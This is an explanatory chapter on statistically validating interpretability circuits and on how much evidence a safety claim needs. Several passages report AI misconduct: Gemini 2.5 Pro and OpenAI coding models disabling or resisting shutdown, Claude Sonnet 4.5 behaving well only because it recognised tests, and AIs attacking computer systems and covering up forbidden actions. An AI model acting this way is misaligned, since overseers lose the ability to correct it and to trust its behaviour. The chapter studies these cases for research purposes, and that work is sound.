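Researchers usually find a proposed circuit by searching through thousands of candidates on a limited set of prompts, whether its nodes are attention heads, neurons or learned features. A circuit that passes an intervention test may therefore have scored well partly by chance. The same search might also return a different circuit on new prompts, or miss other circuits that would have passed the same test.

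### Comparing a circuit with chance

The IOI circuit's faithfulness of 87% is hard to judge without knowing what an arbitrary subgraph would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned such comparisons into statistical tests. They reject a test's null hypothesis only if it would make the observed data very unlikely, with the limit set at 5%.

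Their easiest test compares the proposed circuit with 100 random ones, each built by adding random paths from input to output until it reaches a chosen size. The null hypothesis is that the proposed circuit beats a random one on faithfulness less than 90% of the time. A circuit that wins exactly 90% of the time would have about a 6% chance of beating at least 95 of the 100 random circuits and about a 2% chance of beating at least 96, so a circuit has to beat at least 96 to pass.

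The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than even random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. This shows that the circuit is not an arbitrary subgraph, but that is a low bar for the output of a search, because a random circuit of that size can easily miss edges that the behaviour needs. If a behaviour needs 100 particular edges and a random circuit keeps each edge with a probability of 0.9, the chance that it keeps all of them is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

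Three stricter tests compare the circuit with an ideal one. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outscore each other on a given input. With the tolerance Shi and colleagues chose, the circuit should outscore the model on 40% to 60% of inputs.

The independence test removes the circuit and runs the rest of the model. If the circuit alone performs the task, the remaining model's score on each input should be unrelated to the full model's score on that input. Randomly re-pairing the two sets of scores shows how strong a relation can arise by chance.

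The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges. To measure how much removing an unnecessary edge changes the score, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, then removed one of the added edges. They repeated this 10,000 times for IOI. An edge of the original circuit counts as unnecessary if the test rejects the hypothesis that removing it changes the score more than removing 90% of the added edges does.

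| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs compiled with Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The minimality failures are more informative than the equivalence failures. Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the year circuit's without making either less faithful. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model but ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scores very slightly below the model on every sentence therefore fails, while one that scores far above it on half of the sentences and far below it on the others passes.

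In all three strict tests the null hypothesis favours the circuit, so a circuit can also pass because there was too little data to expose a fault. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens in the equivalence and independence tests.

In another of their tests, removing the IOI circuit did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size. It even did more damage than removing the entire model when the replacement activations came from another sentence, but not when they were zero. Replacing every activation leaves the model processing the other sentence normally, whereas replacing only the circuit's activations mixes two sentences, which may be more disruptive. The damage from removing a circuit is therefore a poor measure of its quality unless other tests support it.

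### Many tests and untrained networks

False positives are a bigger problem when testing GPT-2 small's roughly 32,500 edges than when testing its 144 heads. If each edge had a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 1,600 would pass even if none mattered. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. However, it also makes the search miss many small but real effects.

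The type of error the correction guards against depends on the null hypothesis. In the minimality test, a false positive is a useful edge wrongly called unnecessary, so the correction makes it easier for a circuit to pass. The IOI circuit still failed. The Python documentation circuit passed, although Shi and colleagues could remove a few of its edges without loss.

In the best-known warning about uncorrected tests, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. When they tested thousands of small regions without correcting for the number of tests, they found apparent brain activity, which disappeared after correction. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that interpretability methods are prone to similar "dead salmon" artifacts.

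A network with random weights, which has learned nothing, is the closest equivalent of the salmon. Some popular evidence fails this control, including the feature scores in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* and the flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues tested. But an untrained network still carries its input words forward in scrambled form, so some of its features may respond to recognisable words. Its score is therefore better treated as a baseline for the trained network to exceed than as proof that the method finds nothing real.

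### Looking at the data while it comes in

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value when the sample size is chosen in advance. A researcher who checks the result after every 100 prompts and stops when it looks good has many chances to be wrong. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) instead uses confidence sequences, which give an interval after every observation. The chance that any of these intervals misses the true value is at most 5%.

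The simplest version divides the 5% among all possible sample sizes. The share for sample size n is

δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π² × n²)

and because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the shares add up to 5%. If every score lies between 0 and 1, the interval extends this far on each side of the average:

√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n)

After 2,000 observations, the interval extends 0.070, compared with 0.030 if the sample size had been fixed in advance. Being able to check the results at any time therefore more than doubles the width.

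A second version works like a series of bets and gives much narrower intervals when the scores vary little. To test whether the true average could be 0.90, the researcher starts with a capital of 1 and updates it after each score:

new capital = old capital × (1 + stake × (score − 0.90))

The researcher must choose each stake before seeing the score. If the true average is 0.90, the bets are fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 therefore rules out an average of 0.90 at the 5% level. If every score were 0.97 and the stake were 0.5, each bet would multiply the capital by 1.035, and the capital would reach 20 after 88 scores.

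Asiaee applied both versions to IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads. The score was the share of the logit difference restored by patching these heads. For the 13-head circuit, the betting version needed 102 prompts to establish an average score of at least 0.90 and 357 to establish at least 0.95. The simple version needed 1,875 prompts to establish at least 0.90 and could not establish at least 0.95 within 2,000.

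However, three Name Mover Heads alone scored 0.964, compared with 0.972 for all 13 heads, and reached the 0.90 mark after 110 prompts. As in the "Nobel Peace" example, restoring the last step of a circuit can bring back most of the behaviour. The method estimates the score precisely, but the score barely distinguishes a circuit from its final step. Asiaee also limits each score to the range from 0 to 1, which hides any overshooting.

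The same framework lets a researcher test likely failures more often without biasing the average. Suppose one kind of intervention should make up 10% of the tests but the researcher chooses it 28% of the time. Each of its scores then gets a weight of 0.10/0.28, or about 0.36. In Asiaee's experiments on a network that classifies handwritten digits, this method was valid, but confirming a high score took a median of 3,800 tests when the sampling followed earlier failures, compared with 1,217 when it was random.

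A researcher who scans many circuits and reports the best one still has to correct for the number scanned. The guarantee also covers only the stated inputs and interventions. For example, one simplified version of the digit network agreed with the original in 99% of tests that swapped about a tenth of its units, but in only 69% of tests that swapped half.

### Would a new sample give the same circuit?

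The effect of patching an edge varies from prompt to prompt. Méloux and colleagues measured these effects exactly in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. When the effects were estimated with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Averaging removes much of this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a typical error of 10%. An error of that size hardly matters for a strong edge, but a search keeps only the edges above a cut-off, and the error can move many borderline edges across it.

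Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to see how much the circuits change. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement, so each dataset repeated some prompts and left out others, and searched for a circuit on each. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the model give different answers.

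| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 44% |
| Newly generated prompts | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 15% |

If two circuits have 100 edges each, an index of 0.561 means they share about 72. These figures are averages over GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and the Llama circuits were less stable than GPT-2's. Resampling the same prompts changed a circuit more than rewording them did, which seems odd. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism stays the same under rewording, although individual edges fluctuate. But the rows are not fully comparable, because the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement, one of the three tasks.

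The choice of search settings had an even larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues tried seven variants of EAP and compared each result with the median circuit. The lowest index was 0.071 on IOI and 0.086 on the year task. These figures are less alarming than they look because the circuits were tiny. The IOI figure compares a circuit of nine edges with one of six, and the two share a single edge.

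The IOI circuits from these variants also gave a different answer from the model on 69% to 82% of inputs. The differences between these circuits show that the default output of a search can't be trusted, but they are weaker evidence about circuits that reproduce the model well. The Jaccard index gives every edge equal weight, so it could hide a stable core surrounded by edges that vary from circuit to circuit.

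Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. The overall average in their experiments was far below 0.8.

### A guarantee against changes to the data

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, make stability part of the search. They delete prompts at random, run an existing search method on the rest, and repeat this many times. They certify an edge as part of the circuit if more than a set share of the runs include it, and as outside the circuit if more than that share exclude it. They label the remaining edges undecided and leave them out of the circuit too.

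For IOI they had 100 prompts, deleted each with a probability of 0.95, and required agreement in more than 90% of runs. Each run therefore saw only about five prompts, and few runs depended on any particular one. Suppose that someone changes r of the original prompts. A run is unaffected if it deletes all r of them, which has a probability of 0.95ʳ. At most a share of 1 − 0.95ʳ of the votes can change, so an edge keeps its majority if

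0.90 − (1 − 0.95ʳ) ≥ 0.50

which requires 0.95ʳ to be at least 0.60. This holds up to r = 9. With 99.9% confidence, a certified edge would therefore keep its majority after any nine additions, deletions or substitutions.

Anani and colleagues state the guarantee more strongly, claiming that the certified circuit stays the same, but they prove only that each edge keeps its majority. An edge whose support fell from 91% to 55% would still have a majority but would miss the 90% needed for certification, so a rerun on the edited prompts could leave it out.

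The certified IOI circuit and the circuit from the ordinary search both gave the right answer on all the held-out prompts, but the certified circuit had 58% fewer edges. It still had nearly 13% of the model's edges, and about 4,200 edges is far too many for a person to interpret. On a harder version of the task with distracting clauses, certified circuits reached 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for ordinary ones. Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of settings and reported the best for each task and test set, so these comparisons are probably somewhat optimistic.

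The guarantee covers small edits, such as changing nine of the 100 prompts, but not a new sample. A researcher at another laboratory would probably write all 100 from scratch.

### Many circuits for one task

More data reduces sampling noise, but it doesn't help if several circuits fit the model equally well, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. Méloux and colleagues point out that instability is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it, since some of the variation might disappear with larger samples or better estimates.

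In an earlier study, Méloux's group looked for the problem in networks small enough for them to check every possible circuit. According to a summary by Bayat Makou and colleagues, networks trained on simple logical functions contained several circuits that made no errors. A single circuit could have several valid interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the tests of causal abstraction on the same network. The number of valid explanations rose sharply with network size.

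The number of smallest possible circuits can grow quickly with the number of components, as in a network that decides by majority vote. If three identical components vote and any two are enough to decide the output, there are three such circuits. With five components there are ten, and with 21 there are 352,716. In this example, all the circuits describe the same algorithm.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether rival circuits in ordinary language models are also alike in this way. They used a word-copying task in which the model reads five unrelated words, a sixth word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and should predict the sixth. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, or from a mixture of all four. The researchers ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters,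 which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits differed by band. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 for circuits from the same band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. Circuits for rarer words were also larger in all but the smallest model. From these results alone, a researcher might conclude that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

To test that conclusion, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges that the circuits for all five conditions shared and added the edges found in only one condition. These extra edges raised accuracy in the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as in their own. If they served a special mechanism, they should have helped mainly with the words on which ACDC had found them. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only one to three percentage points.

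Repeated searches within a band gave a similar result. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits from the same band, yet each circuit was about as accurate on the other two searches' test words as on its own. All 75 circuits also beat 100 random subgraphs of the same size, so researchers could not have used a comparison with chance to choose between them.

The core of edges that appeared in all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every edge that appeared in at least three conditions, they closed at least 99% of the gap in all models above 70 million parameters. The core contained most of the previous-token and induction heads that earlier work had linked to copying. The edges outside it seem to include many substitutes, and each search keeps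 some of them and discards others.

In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common ones, but circuits found on common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for common words. In a smaller study of subject–verb agreement, extra edges again helped across frequency bands, but the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger. In four of its five models, circuits for common words transferred better than circuits for rarer ones.

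Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers as a control to check that the same procedure could detect different mechanisms, and it separated the two rules. Circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. These results do not show that the procedure would detect two mechanisms that partly overlap in an ordinary model.

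### Whole components or single edges

Whether rival circuits look different depends on how researchers run them. In edge-level evaluation, only the edges the search selected carry the original signal. In source-level evaluation, a component with even one selected edge keeps all its outgoing edges. If the search selects two of a head's 50 outgoing edges, source-level evaluation keeps the other 48 as well.

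Bayat Makou and colleagues evaluated the strict core, the edges common to all five conditions, at both the edge level and the source level. In the largest Pythia model, it was about 12% accurate at the edge level and about 97% accurate at the source level, a difference of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points. A researcher who used only source-level evaluation would have concluded that the strict core was almost a complete circuit, even though most of its accuracy came from connections the search had not selected.

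Source-level evaluation is a reasonable way to test whether a set of heads is sufficient, as in the original IOI study, but it can't show which connections between those heads matter. It also makes incomplete circuits look more alike than they are, because circuits with the same components but different edges count as the same circuit.

Circuits with the same heads can also differ in what those heads do. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco and colleagues traced a separate IOI circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the circuits fell into families that followed the sentence template, including the order of the names. A Name Mover Head could carry different signals on different templates while playing the same overall role. Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from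 one family works on another family's prompts, so it is unclear whether the families represent different mechanisms. If they do, a circuit averaged over all the templates may not accurately describe the mechanism used on any one template.

### From many circuits to no explanation

These results suggest a sceptical argument:

1. Several different subgraphs pass the same tests for one behaviour.
2. Different subgraphs describe different mechanisms.
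3. The model uses only one of these mechanisms.
4. Passing the tests is the only reason to think that a subgraph describes the mechanism in use.

If all four premises are true, the tests give no reason to accept any one of these circuits as the explanation, because they support its rivals equally well.

The first premise is well supported in tiny networks and in the Pythia models. The usual reply is to reject the second. A subgraph is a list of edges, and two different lists can describe the same computation, as in the majority vote. For word copying, the transfer results support this reply, and so does the effect of removing a circuit. Removing the edges of any one of the 75 circuits reduced the model's accuracy to 0.44% or less. If the rivals were separate, complete mechanisms, removing one should have left another working. They therefore probably share parts the model needs, although removing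 a circuit can also cause damage by mixing activations from two inputs.

This reply is limited because good transfer shows that two circuits give the same answers, not that they reach them by the same steps. Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped the residual stream between inputs from different bands, and in the four larger models the output followed the swapped activation at least 94% of the time. But this figure is for the layer where the swap worked best, usually near the end of the network. The stream may already contain the answer there, so the result gives little evidence of how the model found it. The reply also does not help with the tiny networks in which one circuit had several valid interpretations, since the rivals there are algorithms, not lists of edges.

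The third premise is doubtful for language models. In IOI, for example, the model uses both the name and position signals from the S-Inhibition Heads on the same sentence. Two accounts that each mentioned only one of these signals would be incomplete, but they would not be rivals.

The fourth premise holds only while researchers use only tests that the rival accounts have already passed. The name and position accounts predict the same result for an ordinary IOI sentence, but Wang and colleagues separated them by altering sentences to change only one of the two signals.

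## How much validation a claim needs

Researchers can nearly always think of another test that might separate two rival accounts, so they have to decide when the evidence is good enough. In December 2025, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI published conflicting advice on this within a few days of each other.

### Judging by results on a task

Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of future AI and measures its progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for a larger goal. For example, if the goal is to detect hidden aims in future models, one group can train a hidden aim into a current model, and a second group can try to find it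 without being told what it is.

Their best argument comes from their own work on sparse autoencoders. They spent the first half of 2024 trying to make autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately. They succeeded, but could not say how low the error had to be or what a lower error would allow anyone to do. They learned more by trying the autoencoders on tasks. Their prediction that classifiers built from the learned features would cope better with unfamiliar data proved mostly false, but the autoencoders were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that track whether the model has information about a person. The team now thinks that ambitious reverse engineering should also be judged by what it achieves on tasks.

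They also argue that partial understanding is often enough. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate was unexpectedly 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers then used a technique called steering. They took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour then appeared at a rate of about 8%. The researchers did not need a circuit for how Sonnet recognises a test, and Nanda (2025) says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the field's long pursuit of near-complete understanding had been useless for this problem.

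The pragmatic standard still requires tests that can fail. A hypothesis about a mechanism can pass by predicting what an intervention will do, as long as the prediction isn't only about other interpretability concepts. For example, Nanda, Engels and colleagues prefer evidence that steering with a vector makes a model blackmail people more often over evidence that a feature is causally meaningful and seems to represent awareness of being tested. They also expect stronger justification for work on GPT-2 small, because its quirks may not carry over to modern models. On this view, the IOI circuit matters mainly for what it taught researchers about their methods.

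The standard's weakness is that success on a task can be weak evidence about the mechanism. ROME's edits, for example, succeeded even at layers where causal tracing found little. The vector that Anthropic subtracted from Sonnet might likewise have contained something that caused misbehaviour directly. The DeepMind team doubts this but lists it as a possibility to check.

Others worry about how such a standard affects the field. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that work on a model's internals takes more resources than work on its outputs but has to beat it on the same score, so researchers keep the methods that raise the score, whether or not they produce understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said beforehand what their theories would be good for. Nanda, Engels and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce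 the largest breakthroughs, but disagree among themselves about how much of it to do. They think the field already does too much of it because researchers enjoy it.

### Necessary and sufficient circuits

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the older goal of understanding networks fully. Gao argues that a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, whereas someone who knows why it works can better predict which changes would break it. Understanding the mechanism can also distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same behaviour, such as that a model shares its developers' aims or that it is only pretending to.

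Gao argues that researchers can get feedback on this goal by checking whether a circuit survives causal scrubbing, or whether activations predicted from a feature's description can replace the real ones. He says every existing method scores zero on the strictest metrics anyone can devise, so the field has to use weaker metrics and tighten them as it improves. He thinks the obstacle is social, because a more rigorous circuit for a familiar kind of behaviour looks no more impressive than the earlier one.

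His main evidence is a set of circuits from models that his team trained to have very few connections. The IOI circuit has 26 heads with 64 internal channels each, 1,664 in total, and leaves the MLPs unexplained. Gao reports that in the sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity, and that a person can often understand the whole circuit in a day. His team's test was also somewhat stricter. Wang and colleagues' averages still contained the information that a name comes next, whereas Gao's team averaged over all the kinds of text in the training data, so a circuit had to supply that sort of information itself.

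These results show that a network can learn to do such tasks with small circuits, but not that ordinary networks contain them. Gao guesses that the methods will extend to existing models. He also concedes that the test is weaker than full causal scrubbing, and that randomly chosen neurons in the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits. He next aims to build an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1. Nanda, Engels and colleagues see no sign that models built to be interpretable will become cheap enough to compete with the most capable ones.

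One commenter on Gao's post questions whether full understanding is possible, because a model contains much of the detail of the world it learned from, which is more than any person can hold in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't solve this, since being certain of any answer would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that invalidates it. If the aim is only a stronger argument, the commenter adds, self-repair and negative heads make even that hard, and it is no longer clear how the ambitious programme differs from the pragmatic one. This is a good objection to the goal of understanding a model "fully", but a weaker one to the demand for stricter tests, which can also improve a partial account.

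The two sides differ most over what future systems will be like, which no experiment on a current model can settle. The DeepMind team expects the first really dangerous systems, if they arrive soon, to resemble current language models, so methods that work now would be a reasonable guide. Gao expects very different systems, which would make it more important to know why a method works.

A single study can partly meet both standards. *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings* (Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-choice questions. The model's accuracy fell from 100% to 48.1% when the user first stated a harmful purpose. The paper traced the drop to features for harm and refusal that together reduce attention to the correct answer. Steering against one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, recovering 87% of the loss. Anyone can check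 this result, which came from a claim about the mechanism. But it is better evidence that the feature matters than that the account of attention is right, since weakening refusal by some other route might also have restored the answers.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, has since become more pragmatic. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to focus mainly on a long-term programme to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but over the past year it has shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't express in words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

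One reason Lindsey gives is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic found this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Another reason Lindsey gives is that Claude and other AIs have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to explain why.

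A DeepMind investigation shows how the two reasons are connected. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working on maths problems in a simulated terminal, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown did, it always complied. They didn't need to look inside the model because its written reasoning was informative. If informative reasoning becomes less common, similar investigations will have to rely on internal evidence. The explanation was also specific to that model, since another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

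Lindsey's reasons concern urgency. They make a full circuit analysis of a leading model less likely soon, but don't show that it is impossible. Outsiders can't intervene on the internals of closed models, and two of the few teams with access have made complete reverse engineering a lower priority. More efficient methods could change this, and Cammarata reports that neurons remain about as legible in open models with trillions of parameters. Meanwhile, the most consequential claims about mechanisms may concern single incidents, such as what led a model to attack a particular system. A circuit's average score over thousands of similar sentences does little to test such claims. Investigators have to change one detail of the incident at a time and see whether the behaviour changes as their explanation predicts.

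### Proposals for shared standards

When the same team proposes an explanation, chooses the tests and reports the result, readers have little protection against tests chosen to favour the explanation. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that other researchers should keep checking a study after publication. Their motivating example is the dispute over card shuffles, in which both conflicting papers had passed peer review.

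Their proposal has three parts. The first is a public platform that anyone could add to or revise at any time, for results that rarely become papers, such as failed replications, small counterexamples and partial extensions. The second is a set of guidelines, which experts would write based on the practices that prove useful on the platform. The third is a record of which evidence, assumptions and earlier claims each claim depends on. For IOI, this record would link the original guess that the position signal is a distance to the later experiment with "and" and "alongside" that counted against it.

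The first guidelines they suggest are familiar ones:

- test an explanation on altered and held-out inputs;
- report negative cases and use random samples instead of chosen examples;
- run the method on a random model or scrambled labels;
- support descriptions with interventions, and patching results with several kinds of prompt.

Lan and colleagues cite as precedents a minimum reporting standard for gene-expression experiments, a system for grading medical evidence, and coding rules for car and aircraft software.

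Much of the work would fall to volunteers, at least at first. Lan and colleagues note that researchers already argue about methods on forums and chat servers, where useful criticism soon gets lost, so they expect people to do the same on a better-organised site. They admit that the site would be of little use without active participation. Gao's point about incentives applies here, because checking someone else's circuit takes days and earns less credit than publishing a new one. In fields such as medicine, professional auditors would apply the mature guidelines, but someone would have to pay them, and developers of closed models would have to give them access.

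Another objection is that the field can't yet agree on the right tests. Lan and colleagues' example of a minimality condition requires the circuit to get worse whenever any single component is removed. Unlike Wang and colleagues' criterion, this condition makes no allowance for backup components, so an auditor who applied it would tell researchers to delete backups that really belong in the circuit. Lan and colleagues anticipate problems of this kind. They want the guidelines to be minimal and open to revision, warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and say the system should be tried out before anyone relies on it.

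Researchers would find it easier to agree on what to report than on how much validation is enough. Even if they disagree about the best ablation, they can all state which one they used and how many others they tried. This takes little extra work and lets readers judge whether the evidence is enough for their own purposes.

### A sketch for the next experiment

Suppose a researcher uses direct logit attribution on a few IOI sentences, finds a handful of late heads that favour "Mary", and wants to know which earlier heads to patch next. If this preliminary picture of the circuit is wrong, the next experiment will probably fail and the researcher will lose some time.

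The more time an error could waste, the more checking is worthwhile. If the sketch has a 40% chance of being wrong and the next experiment takes a day, going ahead wastes 0.4 days on average, so a week of validation isn't worthwhile. If the sketch will set the direction of a 60-day project and nobody would notice the error until the end, the expected waste is 24 days, so a five-day test that catches most errors is well worth running. The DeepMind team limits such losses by aiming to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working.

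Even a sketch needs two checks. The researcher should repeat the measurement with the names swapped, to rule out heads that always favour "Mary", and make sure that the next experiment could contradict the sketch. Faithfulness scores, completeness tests and comparisons with random circuits can wait. Researchers should take more care to avoid omissions than false leads, because the next experiment will usually show that a head doesn't matter, but nobody may return to a head that the sketch left out. A quick second search with a method that fails in different ways is therefore often worth the time.

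A mistake in an exploratory sketch does more harm if other people start to treat the sketch as a finding. The doubtful "previous-token" label on a head in Pythia-160M ended up in the reference answers used to judge AI agents. It would have taken the original researchers almost no effort to note what they had and hadn't tested.

### A circuit as evidence of safety

Suppose a developer wants to release a model and argues that it won't help anyone write malware, because a known circuit recognises requests for malware and triggers a refusal. If the argument is wrong and nobody notices, a dangerous model could go into wide use. The developer could also drop other safeguards because they trust the circuit, which would remove the best chance of catching the mistake.

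The safety claim is also of a different kind, because it requires that no harmful request gets past the circuit, including requests that look nothing like those in the tests. Faithfulness would show only that the circuit can produce refusals. Even if 1,000 independent test prompts produce no failures, the true failure rate on such prompts could still be 0.3%, since a circuit with that rate would pass all 1,000 about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A million similar requests might then produce 3,000 failures, and attackers would look for more.

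At least four tests are indispensable for such a claim:

1. Researchers must run the interventions on the model that the developer will release, since further training may change the circuit.
2. They must search for harmful requests that the circuit misses or that the model answers anyway, and report the worst cases as well as the average.
3. They must try the same method on models that someone has secretly trained to misbehave. If it passes those models too, a clean result means nothing.
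4. A team with no stake in the release must repeat the analysis and be free to choose its own tests.

The work on Sonnet 4.5 shows how easily a reassuring result could be wrong. According to the DeepMind post, several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but did not make it blackmail anyone. An auditor who tried only one of these might have concluded that Sonnet behaved well even when it thought the situation was real. The researchers kept looking and found a vector that did reveal misbehaviour. When researchers search until something alarming turns up, the vector itself may be causing the behaviour, but such a false alarm usually leads only to a delay and further investigation.

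No existing circuit passes the strictest tests, so for now a circuit could be only one part of a safety argument. Wiblin (2025), introducing an interview with Nanda, suggests that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be a real help alongside other techniques. Taken literally, those figures mean missing 19% of the concepts the model uses. A monitor that misses that much can still catch many problems, but it can't support a claim that there are none.
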